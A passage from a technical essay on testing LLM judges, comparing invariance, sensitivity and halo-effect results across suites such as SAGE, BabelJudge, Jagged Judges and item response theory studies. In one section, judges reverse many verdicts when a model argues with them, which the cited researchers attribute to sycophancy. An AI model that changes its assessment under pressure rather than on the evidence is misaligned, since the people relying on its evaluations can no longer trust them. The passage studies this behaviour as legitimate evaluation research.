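| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% (11.1) | 62.3% (17.2) | 63.5% (20.3) | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% (15.1) | 73.9% (16.3) | 78.8% (17.3) | 90.6% |

A common suite makes this kind of comparison possible. Llama came first or joint first on three benchmarks and a close second on the fourth. It cost about a twentieth as much as Claude or GPT-4o per percentage point of accuracy. On these tests, a team that assumed the most expensive model was the best judge would have wasted money.

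All four judges did worst on PERSUADE, partly because matching one of six scores is harder than matching one of two. The expected score is also the target label rather than the judge's own score for the original essay, so a judge that marked every essay one point too low would fail all the invariance tests even if no alteration changed its score.

The repeated-call test gives a rough baseline because it leaves the essays unaltered. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the target 37.5% of the time in that test, compared with 35.0%, 52.5% and 40.0% in the three layout tests. These figures don't show that formatting did any harm, so they give little support to Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting disturbs judges more than rewording does. The HarmBench results support it better. The judges scored 68.2% on unaltered responses and 71.7% on paraphrases, but only 50.0% to 61.7% after layout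 changes.

### What the correlations describe

To put the low PERSUADE scores in context, Dev and colleagues report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the judges' scores and the target scores, but these come only from the synthetic ordinal test. Exact matches were also more common on that test, at 58% to 77%, and these percentages fit a sample of 31 essays, not ten. High correlations are easier to achieve on this test because its essays are meant to cover the whole scale evenly and a model has already confirmed that they differ as intended.

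Other tests do show low exact-match rates alongside high correlations. When Claude scored unaltered essays, its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the targets but differed from them by 0.9 points on average. Like the strict judge in the earlier example, it put the essays in nearly the right order while using the scale differently.

The paraphrase test shows the opposite problem, because its exact-match rate makes the judges look more robust than its other metrics do. That rate averaged 60%, the highest of any invariance test on PERSUADE, but the correlation was only 0.33 for Claude and 0.43 for Gemini, and both judges were off by 1.2 points on average. Since they matched many of the targets exactly, they must have missed the others by about two points or more on average.

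The volatility figures need more caution. Claude's scores varied most between tests on PERSUADE and least on HarmBench, while Gemini's varied most on HarmBench and least on PERSUADE. Dev and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness depends on the task. FORTRESS shows the same pattern as HarmBench, which makes PERSUADE the exception. But most tests used only ten samples, so a single item could move a score by 10 percentage points, and the reversal may be due to chance.

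The label-flip results are more worrying. The judges gave the expected verdict on an average of 63% of the rewritten responses on HarmBench and just 50% on FORTRESS, which is no better than chance. Either the judges missed obvious violations, or the rewriting model failed to produce them. Human reviewers accepted the samples without edits on HarmBench, FORTRESS and PERSUADE. On AgentHarm, they edited 14 of the 16 records with planted violations, mainly because safety restrictions had limited the model that wrote them. A shared suite saves a lot of work, but someone still has to check that its texts were altered as intended.

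### SAGE, BabelJudge and Jagged Judges

Other suites change different things. SAGE checks a judge's choices for contradictions. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages good answers to test whether a judge detects the damage. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tests both trivial changes to the prompt and arguments meant to change the judge's verdict.

| Suite | What it changes | What counts as failure | Main result |
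|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, from Feng and colleagues | The order of the answers, in every pairing of six answers to a question | A verdict that changes after the swap, or choices that fit no single ranking | On similar answers, the best of 13 judges was inconsistent on 25% of pairs |
| BabelJudge, from KC | A good answer, by cutting, shuffling or padding it, removing names or corrupting numbers; also the order of the answers | Choosing the damaged answer, or changing the verdict after the swap | One small judge chose the better answer 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili, ties excluded |
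| *Jagged Judges* | The system prompt, the order of arguments, and the pushback after a verdict | A reversed binary verdict, or a move of at least two points on a scale of 1 to 5 | Nine judges changed 2–9% of verdicts after trivial changes, 25–71% under scripted pushback and 62–91% when another model argued with them |

SAGE needs no labels. Judges that did badly on it also tended to make more errors on two labeled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. But a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on SAGE, because its verdicts would stay the same when the answers were swapped and would fit a single ranking.

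Feng and colleagues also ran their test on people, who were inconsistent on 33% of the harder pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25%, but the human figure also includes ordinary disagreement between readers, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 44% of the harder pairs, although the figure for GPT-5 in the paper's abstract is nearly a quarter.

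BabelJudge would catch a judge that called everything a tie, because it includes pairs in which one answer is supposed to be worse. The judge it tested scored 0.71 in Hindi and 0.55 in Swahili on a composite measure that combines accuracy and consistency and deducts points for bias. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict for only 48% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. These results come from one model and ten original answers per language, so they are more useful as a warning than as an estimate. The changes meant to make answers worse may also do different amounts of damage in different languages. One of them removes capitalised words and others that look like names, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters.

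The largest numbers in *Jagged Judges* apply to a judge that people can argue with. The shop's judge gives one score and stops, so the relevant figure is the 2–9% for trivial changes, unless staff can appeal their scores. *Jagged Judges* also deliberately used borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates were 5 to 13 percentage points lower under scripted pushback but almost the same under a persuasive model.

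Most changed verdicts moved away from the correct label, 56% to 63% of them under scripted pushback and 70% when another model argued with the judge. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, but chance is a simpler explanation for at least some of it. If a judge answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and then reverses some verdicts at random, about 60% of the reversals will be mistakes.

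A suite should include more than trivial changes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine judges under trivial changes, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. For seven of the nine judges, the kinds of pressure that worked best on one dataset also tended to work best on others, although the rates and the ranking of the judges differed. A common test could therefore help a team find a judge's weak points, but the team would need to test the judge on its own task to learn how often those weak points cause errors.

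## The case for separate tests for each metric

A completeness judge passes RAND's length test if it gives a longer version of a text the same score. A good conciseness judge would give the longer version a lower score, so it would fail the test.

Whether an edit should change a score depends on what the score measures. A change of register should affect a score for tone, but not one for calibration, which measures whether claims stay within their evidence. If a fixed list of harmless edits includes changes of register, it will produce false alarms for a judge of tone. If the list omits them, the test won't show whether a judge of calibration can ignore them.

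The size of an edit does not show whether it changes the correct verdict on a claim. Swapping "some" for "all" can change the verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. Specialists also misclassify edits. Chen and colleagues originally listed adding a hedge, such as "may" or "possibly", as harmless to calibration. They removed it from the list because a hedge weakens a claim, and their judges were supposed to notice such changes.

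Only a few edits, such as swapping the order of two answers, probably shouldn't change the score on any metric, and a shared suite can still include those. Even an extra blank line, which has nothing to do with warmth, might affect readability. And edits that should leave the score unchanged can't show whether a warmth judge lowers its score when a reply becomes colder.

### Invariance and sensitivity as a pair

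Chen and colleagues turn this argument into two measurements. They use the word "construct" for the quality that a judge is supposed to score. For a fixed criterion, J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, y\*(x) is the correct verdict, and T(x) is the text after an edit T. The edit is construct-preserving if y\*(T(x)) = y\*(x) and construct-changing if y\*(T(x)) ≠ y\*(x). The two measurements are:

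S = probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), over construct-preserving edits

R = probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), over construct-changing edits

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. Suppose the shop makes 100 edits that shouldn't affect the warmth of its replies and 100 that should. If the judge keeps its verdict after 95 of the first 100 and changes it after 30 of the second 100, S is 0.95 and R is 0.30. A perfect judge would score 1 on both.

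A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, so it passes every invariance test. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Neither judge assesses the quality in question, and the average of S and R is 0.5 for both. Chen and colleagues therefore report S and R separately and never give R without S.

S and R don't constrain each other, because they are measured on different sets of edits. The proof uses a hypothetical judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after a construct-preserving edit and changes it with probability r after a construct-changing one, where s and r can each take any value from 0 to 1. No real judge works like this, since it would have to identify each edit's type. The proof therefore shows only that a high S guarantees nothing about R, and the two may still be related in practice.

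In practice, R and S both depend on how far a score must move to count as a different verdict. Suppose a judge scores warmth from 0 to 100. A threshold of two points will catch more of the real differences in warmth, so R will be high, but also more of the judge's random variation, so S will be low. A threshold of 20 points will raise S and lower R. Each judge therefore has a curve of possible R and S pairs, with one pair for each threshold.

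This can make a worse judge look more sensitive. Suppose that, at their usual settings, one judge has an R of 0.70 and an S of 0.60, and another has an R of 0.50 and an S of 0.95. If the second judge's R would rise to 0.85 when its S is lowered to 0.60, it is the better judge, despite its lower reported R. A fair comparison measures both judges' R at the same S.

### Results for seven judges

Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims from four domains went further than their evidence. They collected graded scores and chose a cut-off for each judge that gave an S of at least 0.90. After human annotators confirmed which edits should change the verdict, 246 construct-changing edits and 96 construct-preserving ones remained.

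On average, R was 0.319 and S was 0.945, meaning the judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of the edits that mattered and 5.5% of those that did not. The last two columns of the table split the edits that mattered into those that widened a claim's scope and those that increased its strength.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
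| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

A team that looked only at S would have chosen GLM or Llama, the two least sensitive judges. Llama kept its verdict after 91% of the edits that should have changed it.

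The judges' actual S differs even though they all had to meet the same minimum, so this isn't quite the fair comparison described above. GLM and Llama have the highest S, and stricter cut-offs may explain part of their low R. GLM had only two usable cut-offs to choose from.

Haiku has a different weakness, in that it gave the same score only 41% of the time when it rescored an item at temperature zero. However, its verdict changed after only 8.3% of the harmless edits, so random variation can't explain much of its R of 0.561.

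R is also a conservative estimate of what judges detect, because a judge may detect that a claim has become a little stronger and still place it on the same side of the threshold. The harmless edits may make the judges look better than they are, since they cover only changes of format, register and clause order. Chen and colleagues had planned to include two kinds of lengthening, but the annotators couldn't agree that these were harmless.

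The researchers argue that the low average isn't due to a weak set of judges, because even the best one missed more than 40% of the changes. But all seven are small or inexpensive models, and Haiku did much better than most of the others, so a leading model might do better still. The paper doesn't report separate results for the four domains, and because every item is a scientific sentence, the shop can't use the figures to estimate how sensitive a judge would be to warmth.

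R depends on the edits as well as the judge. Nearly any judge would notice if Tom's apology became an insult, but fewer would notice if "I'm sorry" became "Apologies". So the MAWILE results given earlier, in which judges detected 53% to 69% of deliberate damage, don't contradict an average R of 0.319. If two companies write their own edits, they can't compare their judges' R, which is a disadvantage of separate tests.

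### A gap within a single metric

Edits to scope change how many situations a claim covers, for example by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins". Edits to strength change how firmly the claim is stated, as when "may improve" becomes "substantially improves". In both cases, the new claim goes further than the evidence supports.

The judges' average R was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121. The size of the edits doesn't explain the gap, since the median change in length was about 5% for both kinds of edit. Disagreement among the annotators doesn't explain it either, because the gap was 0.125 on the items where all three gave the same answer.

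The gap is still less certain than Chen and colleagues suggest. They predicted a gap of 0.33 and decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. When they resampled the sentences, the plausible range was 0.052 to 0.189, which includes values below 0.10. They stress that the gap has the same sign for all seven judges, but for Llama it is only 0.003.

The detection rates for the two groups of edits also overlap. Judges noticed 45% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "often" changed to "always", and only 21% of deleted hedges. But they noticed 38% of deleted conditions, which count as edits to strength, and only 30% of edits that widened the population, which count as edits to scope. They also noticed only 24% of added intensifiers, such as "substantially", so a tendency to overlook deleted words can't fully explain what they missed.

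The paper's abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but the researchers say later in the paper that they did not measure this. They also did not run their planned test of panels and repeated judging, so the idea that these would raise S without raising R is still a prediction.

One kind of edit isn't enough to test a metric. A warmth judge might lower its score when Tom stops mentioning the birthday, but not when "I'm sorry" becomes "We regret any inconvenience". If the shop tested only the birthday edit, it would overestimate how well the judge measures warmth.

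### Earlier tests of the same kind

Chen and colleagues overstate the novelty of their work when they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the sensitivity of judges before. RAND's suite, which they cite, includes the label-flip test. Two older papers that they don't cite had gone further by aiming each edit at a particular quality.

The method was in use before LLM judges were common. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) adapted the CheckList method to test 25 programs that automatically score the output of natural language generation (NLG) on six tasks, including translation and summarisation. Its 34 templates for editing text covered 18 qualities, and each template was designed to damage only one quality. Other templates made harmless changes, such as replacing "2 hours" with "two hours".

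Fifteen annotators rated how much damage each template did. The researchers then compared the change in a program's score with the change in the human score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (program's score after − program's score before)

Suppose an edit turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday". If people lower their score by 0.8 and the program lowers its score by 0.1, the deviation is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, so the program underreacted. If the edit is harmless and the program lowers its score by 0.3, the deviation is +0.3, so the program overreacted. The same formula covers both directional and invariance tests.

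BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the best metrics at matching human ratings, but their scores barely changed when a negation or a different number altered the meaning of a translation. BLEURT and MoverScore detected jumbled words, but BERTScore did not. Correlations with human ratings had not revealed these faults, which counts against relying on those ratings alone.

Sai and colleagues also gave a reason not to combine qualities into one score. In most of the datasets they examined, human ratings of different qualities had correlations below 0.5. The highest correlation was 0.76, between ratings of how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was.

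Most of the programs gave only one overall score, so nobody could test whether they confused fluency with coherence. An LLM judge can be tested for this because its prompt names the quality to score. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied 18 edits to each of 1,000 texts and asked judges to score the original and edited versions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Each edit targeted a criterion, so the score on that criterion should fall while scores on unrelated criteria stay the same.

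The table shows how far the average scores from GPT-3.5 fell after five of the edits.

| Edit | Target | Drop on target | Drop on coherence | Drop on fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 3.27 |
| Wrong connecting words | Coherence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Sentences in a different order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
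| Facts that contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.91 | 2.80 |

The two edits aimed at coherence changed the coherence score by less than 0.2, and both changed the fluency score slightly more. Contradicting the source lowered the coherence score by 2.91, even though a text can be wrong about its source and still be coherent. A team that saw only the coherence scores would have learned more about the texts' accuracy than about their coherence.

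Misspellings lowered fluency scores by an average of 3.27 and coherence scores by 1.16. Only the drop in coherence is an error, because the researchers' definition of fluency includes correct grammar. The averages don't show how the scores changed on individual texts. An average drop of 0.15, for example, could mean that the judge took a whole point off 150 of the 1,000 texts and didn't change the rest.

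GPT-4 responded better than GPT-3.5 to edits that targeted the criterion being scored, but it was worse at ignoring unrelated edits, especially those that introduced grammatical errors or contradictions. More detailed definitions made little difference to GPT-3.5, and telling judges to use only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Even with the criterion left blank, the judges showed the same sensitivity to errors and contradictions. These models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but a team can't assume that better wording in the rubric will stop a judge from confusing two metrics.

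Hu and colleagues had run both directional and invariance tests on LLM judges two years before Chen and colleagues published their paper. Chen and colleagues made two useful improvements to this existing method. They added rates that hold S above a common minimum, and their annotators checked every edit, whereas Hu and colleagues' annotators checked the edits to only four texts.

### Five edits to Tom's reply

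The same method works for the shop. The table lists five edits to Tom's reply and the effect each should have under the shop's rubric. Question marks show cells a reasonable person could dispute.

| Edit | Warmth | Conciseness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the words about the birthday | Down | Unchanged (?) | Unchanged |
| Cut the sentence about the refund | Unchanged (?) | Unchanged | Down |
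| Add "So you can expect it on Friday." after the delivery date | Unchanged | Down | Unchanged |
| Add "I know how worrying this must be so close to the day." after the apology | Up | Down (?) | Unchanged |
| Change Leeds to Derby | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

For each metric, the cells marked "up" or "down" measure R and the cells marked "unchanged" measure S. Combining the two into one pass rate would be a mistake, because a judge that never changed its scores would be right in 10 of the 15 cells.

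The edits work best in combination. Suppose the warmth judge scores replies only by length, giving longer ones higher scores. It lowers the score when the birthday is removed and raises it when the sympathetic sentence is added, so its R for warmth is a perfect 1. But it also lowers the score when the refund is removed and raises it when Tom repeats the date, so it is right in only one of the three "unchanged" cells and its S is 0.33. A shop that tested only the two edits aimed at warmth would trust a judge that measures length.

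Unexpected changes also show which metrics a judge confuses. If removing the refund sentence lowers the warmth score, the judge may be treating completeness as part of warmth. If the completeness score rises when Tom adds the sympathetic sentence, warmth is influencing the completeness score. If all three scores fall after every cut, the judge may be basing them all on one general impression, which is called the halo effect.

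Testing one reply isn't enough, because a judge's scores may vary even when the reply stays the same. The shop could make each of the five edits to 100 replies, then compare how often the scores change with how often they change when the judge rescores the unedited replies. If the warmth score changes on 4% of the unedited replies and 5% of those without the refund sentence, there is little sign that the judge confuses warmth with another metric. A change on 20% of the replies without that sentence would suggest that it does.

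With three metrics, this would take 1,800 judgments, less than a tenth of the number in a full run of SAGE. Writing and checking 500 edited replies would take more effort. A program could swap the place names, but a person or another model would have to write most of the rest.

Small oversights can also spoil a test. An edit meant to remove information has to remove it everywhere it appears. Cutting "and should reach you on Friday" doesn't fully remove the delivery date, because Tom's last sentence offers a replacement if the parcel hasn't arrived by Friday evening. Maya could still work out when to expect it, so a completeness judge's score could be correct even if it didn't change.

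All three judges can use the same edited replies, since only the expected results differ. This weakens the case against a shared suite. A group of companies could share the edits, as long as each metric had its own column of expected results. They could then compare two warmth judges on the same edits, if they agreed on what warmth meant.

### Cells that people could dispute

The refund is the hardest case in the table. The rubric defines warmth as concern for the customer, and refunding the fee could be a practical way to show it. Ignoring Maya's request could also make the reply seem colder, no matter how kind the apology is. If the warmth score falls after this edit, the judge may be confusing two metrics, or it may be scoring warmth as many customers would.

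The other doubtful cells both concern conciseness. The words about the birthday don't form a separate sentence, so cutting them shouldn't affect a score based on unnecessary sentences. But a manager who takes conciseness to mean using few words would expect the score to rise. The same manager would expect adding the sympathetic sentence to lower the score, while someone who considers sympathy necessary in an apology would expect no change.

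The problem also affects more tightly defined qualities. Hu and colleagues' definition of fluency explicitly ruled out repetition, but their annotators did not mark repetitive texts down for fluency, and GPT-3.5 lowered its score by only 0.20. Whether GPT-3.5 failed depends on whether it is measured against the definition or the annotators. The researchers also separated facts that contradict the source from facts that the source can't confirm, but their annotators tended to treat a contradiction as both.

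The shop can rewrite the rubric to settle a doubtful cell, ask people to decide, or leave the cell out. Leaving it out takes the least work, and the warmth column would still have two cells that measure R and two that measure S. But if the shop leaves out every cell that people argue about, it will test its judges only on easy cases. The average would then overstate how well they judge a metric such as warmth, where many real replies are borderline.

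Hu and colleagues excluded highly subjective qualities, such as how interesting a text is, and Chen and colleagues chose a quality that small edits could change cleanly. Neither study shows that separate tests work equally well for warmth, which is a serious limit on the method.

### Reversing the criterion

A tester can also keep the text the same and reverse the criterion. If a judge accepts that Tom's reply shows concern for Maya, it should reject the statement that the reply shows no concern for her. Because the reply doesn't change, its length and style can't explain a change of verdict, and the tester doesn't have to write new replies.

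In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran this test on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They had first trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did much better than chance. Some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, and the classifier's success doesn't prove that the judge was ignoring the replies. Reversing the criterion avoids this objection because it compares two verdicts on the same reply.

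The researchers took 1,000 conversations and had the model Mistral-7B reverse one criterion for each. Gemma and LLaMA wrote the replies, and a single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored them all. The judge gave the expected pair of opposite verdicts in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

| Verdicts on the criterion and its reverse | Gemma's replies | LLaMA's replies |
|---|---|---|
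| One satisfied, the other not | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Neither satisfied | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both satisfied | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In most cases, the judge marked the reply as satisfying neither version. Across both versions, only about 9% of its verdicts on Gemma's replies and 19% on LLaMA's were "satisfied", so it behaved much like a judge that rejects everything.

But a judge can be right to reject both versions of a criterion. Suppose the criterion is that a reply advises the patient to see a doctor. Every reply satisfies either this criterion or its negation, which is that the reply doesn't give this advice. But a reply that never mentions doctors satisfies neither the criterion nor its opposite, which is that the reply advises the patient not to see a doctor. Bagaria and colleagues describe their criteria as reversed, which could mean negations or opposites. If many were opposites, the low figures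 exaggerate the judge's failures. Only accepting both versions is clearly an error, and the judge rarely did that.

The shop can easily negate completeness, because a reply either answers every question or leaves at least one unanswered. Warmth is harder to negate, because a plain, polite reply may be neither warm nor cold. The shop could ask for separate scores for warmth and coldness, each from 1 to 5, and check that one tends to fall as the other rises. A judge that gave Tom's reply a 5 for both would be rewarding something other than warmth.

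The researchers also ran the more familiar test, in which the criterion stays the same and the reply changes. Mistral-7B wrote one reply to satisfy each criterion and another to violate it, and the same judge scored both. The judge accepted the good reply and rejected the bad one in 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. It gave both replies the same verdict in 44.4% (the paper's text gives 39.6%, but its counts add up to 44.4%). Confusion between negations and opposites can't explain these results, although Mistral may not always have written the replies as instructed. The judge is a small model from 2024, so a current one may do much better.

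In the remaining 17.8% of pairs, the judge rejected the good reply and accepted the bad one. Chen and colleagues' R counts any change of verdict, so it would include these pairs and give the judge a sensitivity of about 0.56 instead of 0.38. The shop should therefore record which way each score moves, because a judge that gives Tom's reply a higher warmth score after the birthday is removed is responding to the edit but not measuring warmth.

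## Whether robustness on one metric predicts robustness on another

Suppose irrelevant edits change 4% of the judge's warmth scores. If that figure also predicts how often they change its completeness scores, one test is enough for both metrics. Otherwise the shop has to test each metric separately.

Robustness on one metric could predict which judge is more robust on another without predicting the flip rate itself. Suppose judge A has a flip rate of 4% on warmth and 8% on completeness, while judge B has 10% and 14%. Testing warmth alone would underestimate both completeness rates but still identify the judge with the lower flip rate. Tests therefore need to check both whether a judge's flip rate stays about the same across metrics and whether the ranking of judges does.

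### Comparisons across tasks

Hassell and colleagues used MAWILE to test the same three judges on three datasets. The judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10, chose the better of two answers to search queries from Search Arena, and marked solutions to GSM8K maths problems as right or wrong. The table shows how often irrelevant edits changed their verdicts. Where there is a range, the two figures come from edits written by different models.

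| Judge | MT-Bench (score) | Search Arena (choice) | GSM8K (right or wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.4–2.8% | 13.8–16.0% | 3.6–3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7–6.0% | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.7–12.2% | 8.1–8.6% | 0.3–0.6% |

Gemma was the steadiest judge on MT-Bench and the least steady on the other two datasets. A team that used the MT-Bench results to choose a judge for search answers would have chosen the least steady of the three. Gemma almost never changed its choice of search answer on repeats, so run-to-run variation can't explain its unsteadiness there.

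This is only indirect evidence about metrics, because the task, the scale, the format of the verdict and the edits all differed between the datasets. A one-point change didn't count as a flip on MT-Bench, while any change of choice counted on Search Arena. A judge that gave nearly every conversation the same score would therefore have looked very steady on MT-Bench. With only three judges, two unrelated rankings also have a one-in-six chance of being exact opposites.

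The judges' ranking for detecting deliberate damage was the same on MT-Bench and GSM8K, with DeepSeek detecting the most and Gemma the least, whichever model wrote the edits. But detection rates differed between the benchmarks. Gemma detected about half of the damage on MT-Bench and only 9–10% on GSM8K.

A larger comparison, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), removes one of these complications. The researchers reworded the instructions given to 25 judges on four tasks: deciding whether a statement was true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Rewording reduced agreement on every task, even after the researchers allowed for ordinary variation between runs, but the loss on coherence was about three times the next largest. A five-point scale offers more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no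 question, so the researchers also reduced the coherence scores to two categories, and coherence still had the largest loss.

Of the 16 judges with steady enough baselines on all four tasks, 14 lost the most agreement on coherence. A team that used stability on factual accuracy to predict stability on coherence would have been too optimistic about almost all of them. However, each task used different texts, and summaries might be hard to judge consistently on any metric. A fairer comparison needs several metrics on the same texts.

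### Different metrics on the same texts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made this kind of comparison with seven judges. Item response theory comes from exam research, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In this study, each text takes the place of a student and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. The model for a text of quality θ is:

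probability of a score of at least k = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the score responds to quality. Each wording of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but a text's quality, θ, is the same for all of them. The researchers used four wordings: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

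They then calculated reliability, ρ, which is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. For chatbot responses from the TopicalChat dataset, the seven judges had a ρ of only 0.34–0.53 on understandability. On the other four metrics, ρ was 0.70–0.87, apart from GPT-4o's 0.57 on naturalness. (The paper's text overlooks this exception, which appears in its table.)

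This evidence for separate tests is weaker than it looks, because ρ depends on more than the judge. The judges scored understandability as yes or no, and naturalness, coherence and engagingness on three-point scales. When the researchers gave naturalness a five-point scale, GPT-4o's ρ rose from 0.57 to 0.95. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because groundedness was also a yes-or-no metric and had a ρ of 0.70–0.73. But if nearly all the responses were understandable, there was little variation in quality to detect. Zhu makes this objection to the study, which treats a ρ below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

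Choi and colleagues' other statistic, C_V, comes closer to measuring robustness. For each wording of the prompt, they grouped the texts by score and measured how much the estimated quality varied within the groups. C_V is the standard deviation of this figure across the four wordings, divided by its mean. A lower value means a steadier judge, and they consider values below 0.10 acceptable. The table shows their results for news summaries from SummEval, where all four metrics used a five-point scale.

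| Judge | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In these results, knowing which judge is steadiest on one metric doesn't help a team choose a judge for another. GPT-4o mini was the steadiest judge on relevance and coherence and the least steady on consistency and fluency. GPT-4o was first or second on three metrics and last on coherence. The rank correlations between pairs of metrics run from −0.81 (fluency and coherence) to 0.46 (consistency and fluency) and average about −0.1.

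This is more direct evidence than MAWILE's, but C_V is not a flip rate. If typos in the prompt made a judge lower every score by one point, the groups would stay the same and C_V would be zero. Each value also comes from only four wordings, and the formula doesn't subtract ordinary variation between runs. If the values are mostly noise, the rankings would look unrelated even if each judge were equally steady on every metric.

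Sensitivity again seems to carry over better. Chen and colleagues' seven judges rank in the same order at detecting changes in scope as at detecting changes in strength, apart from one tie. But the two kinds of edit test the same metric, and each judge had a single cut-off for them, so a judge with a strict cut-off would do badly on both.

### Severity and new versions of a model

*LLM Judges as Raters* audited essay scoring with a crossed design, in which every judge scores every text. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times on five competencies. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays, because the provider had withdrawn the twelfth by then. The main measure was severity, a judge's tendency to give lower scores than other raters.

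On the Brazilian essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. These differences didn't show in the judges' correlations with the human scores, which were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

How severely a judge scored depended on the rubric. When the judges gave the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Some became more severe and others less severe.

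Rewording the rubric changed the ranking of judges by severity more on the English essays than on the Brazilian Portuguese ones. The reported rank correlations imply that about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges switched order on the English essays, compared with about 3 on the Portuguese ones. A team that had tested its rubric only in Portuguese would have overestimated the ranking's robustness.

Robustness may not even carry over to the next version of the same model. The audit compared five older models with newer ones from the same provider, and severity changed by 19 to 133 points in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less severe than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 was much more severe than either. A team whose provider updates the model would need to repeat its tests, including those for metrics the judge had already passed.

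### What a strong halo implies

If a judge bases its scores for warmth, conciseness and completeness on one general impression, an irrelevant edit that changes the impression will change all three scores. The flip rate on one metric would then predict the flip rates on the others, as the common test requires. But all three scores would measure the same impression, so two of them would be useless to the shop. Separate tests like those on Tom's reply would reveal this problem.

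Hu and colleagues found signs of a halo effect in GPT-3.5. Its scores for different qualities of a summary usually correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' scores did. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' ratings of a different quality better than their ratings of the same quality.

Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. The essay audit therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then measured how the prediction errors correlated between each pair of competencies. The average correlation was 0.26 for the LLM judges and 0.15 for trained human raters, which suggested that the LLM judges had the stronger halo effect.

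However, the human raters had scored different essays on different qualities. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, the result reversed. The typical judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.36 to 0.59 for the human raters. The human figures had risen from between 0 and 0.26 because the model now included the judges. There is therefore no good evidence that these judges had a stronger halo than people.

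Asking for each score in a separate call reduced the median halo among six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used separate judgments as its main method for this reason. If the shop makes the same change, it should repeat its robustness tests, because flip rates that matched when one call produced all the scores may no longer match.

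### How many items a flip rate needs

Many apparent differences between metrics could be due to small samples. Most of Dev and colleagues' tests, whose results varied between benchmarks, used only ten items. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion p measured on n items:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

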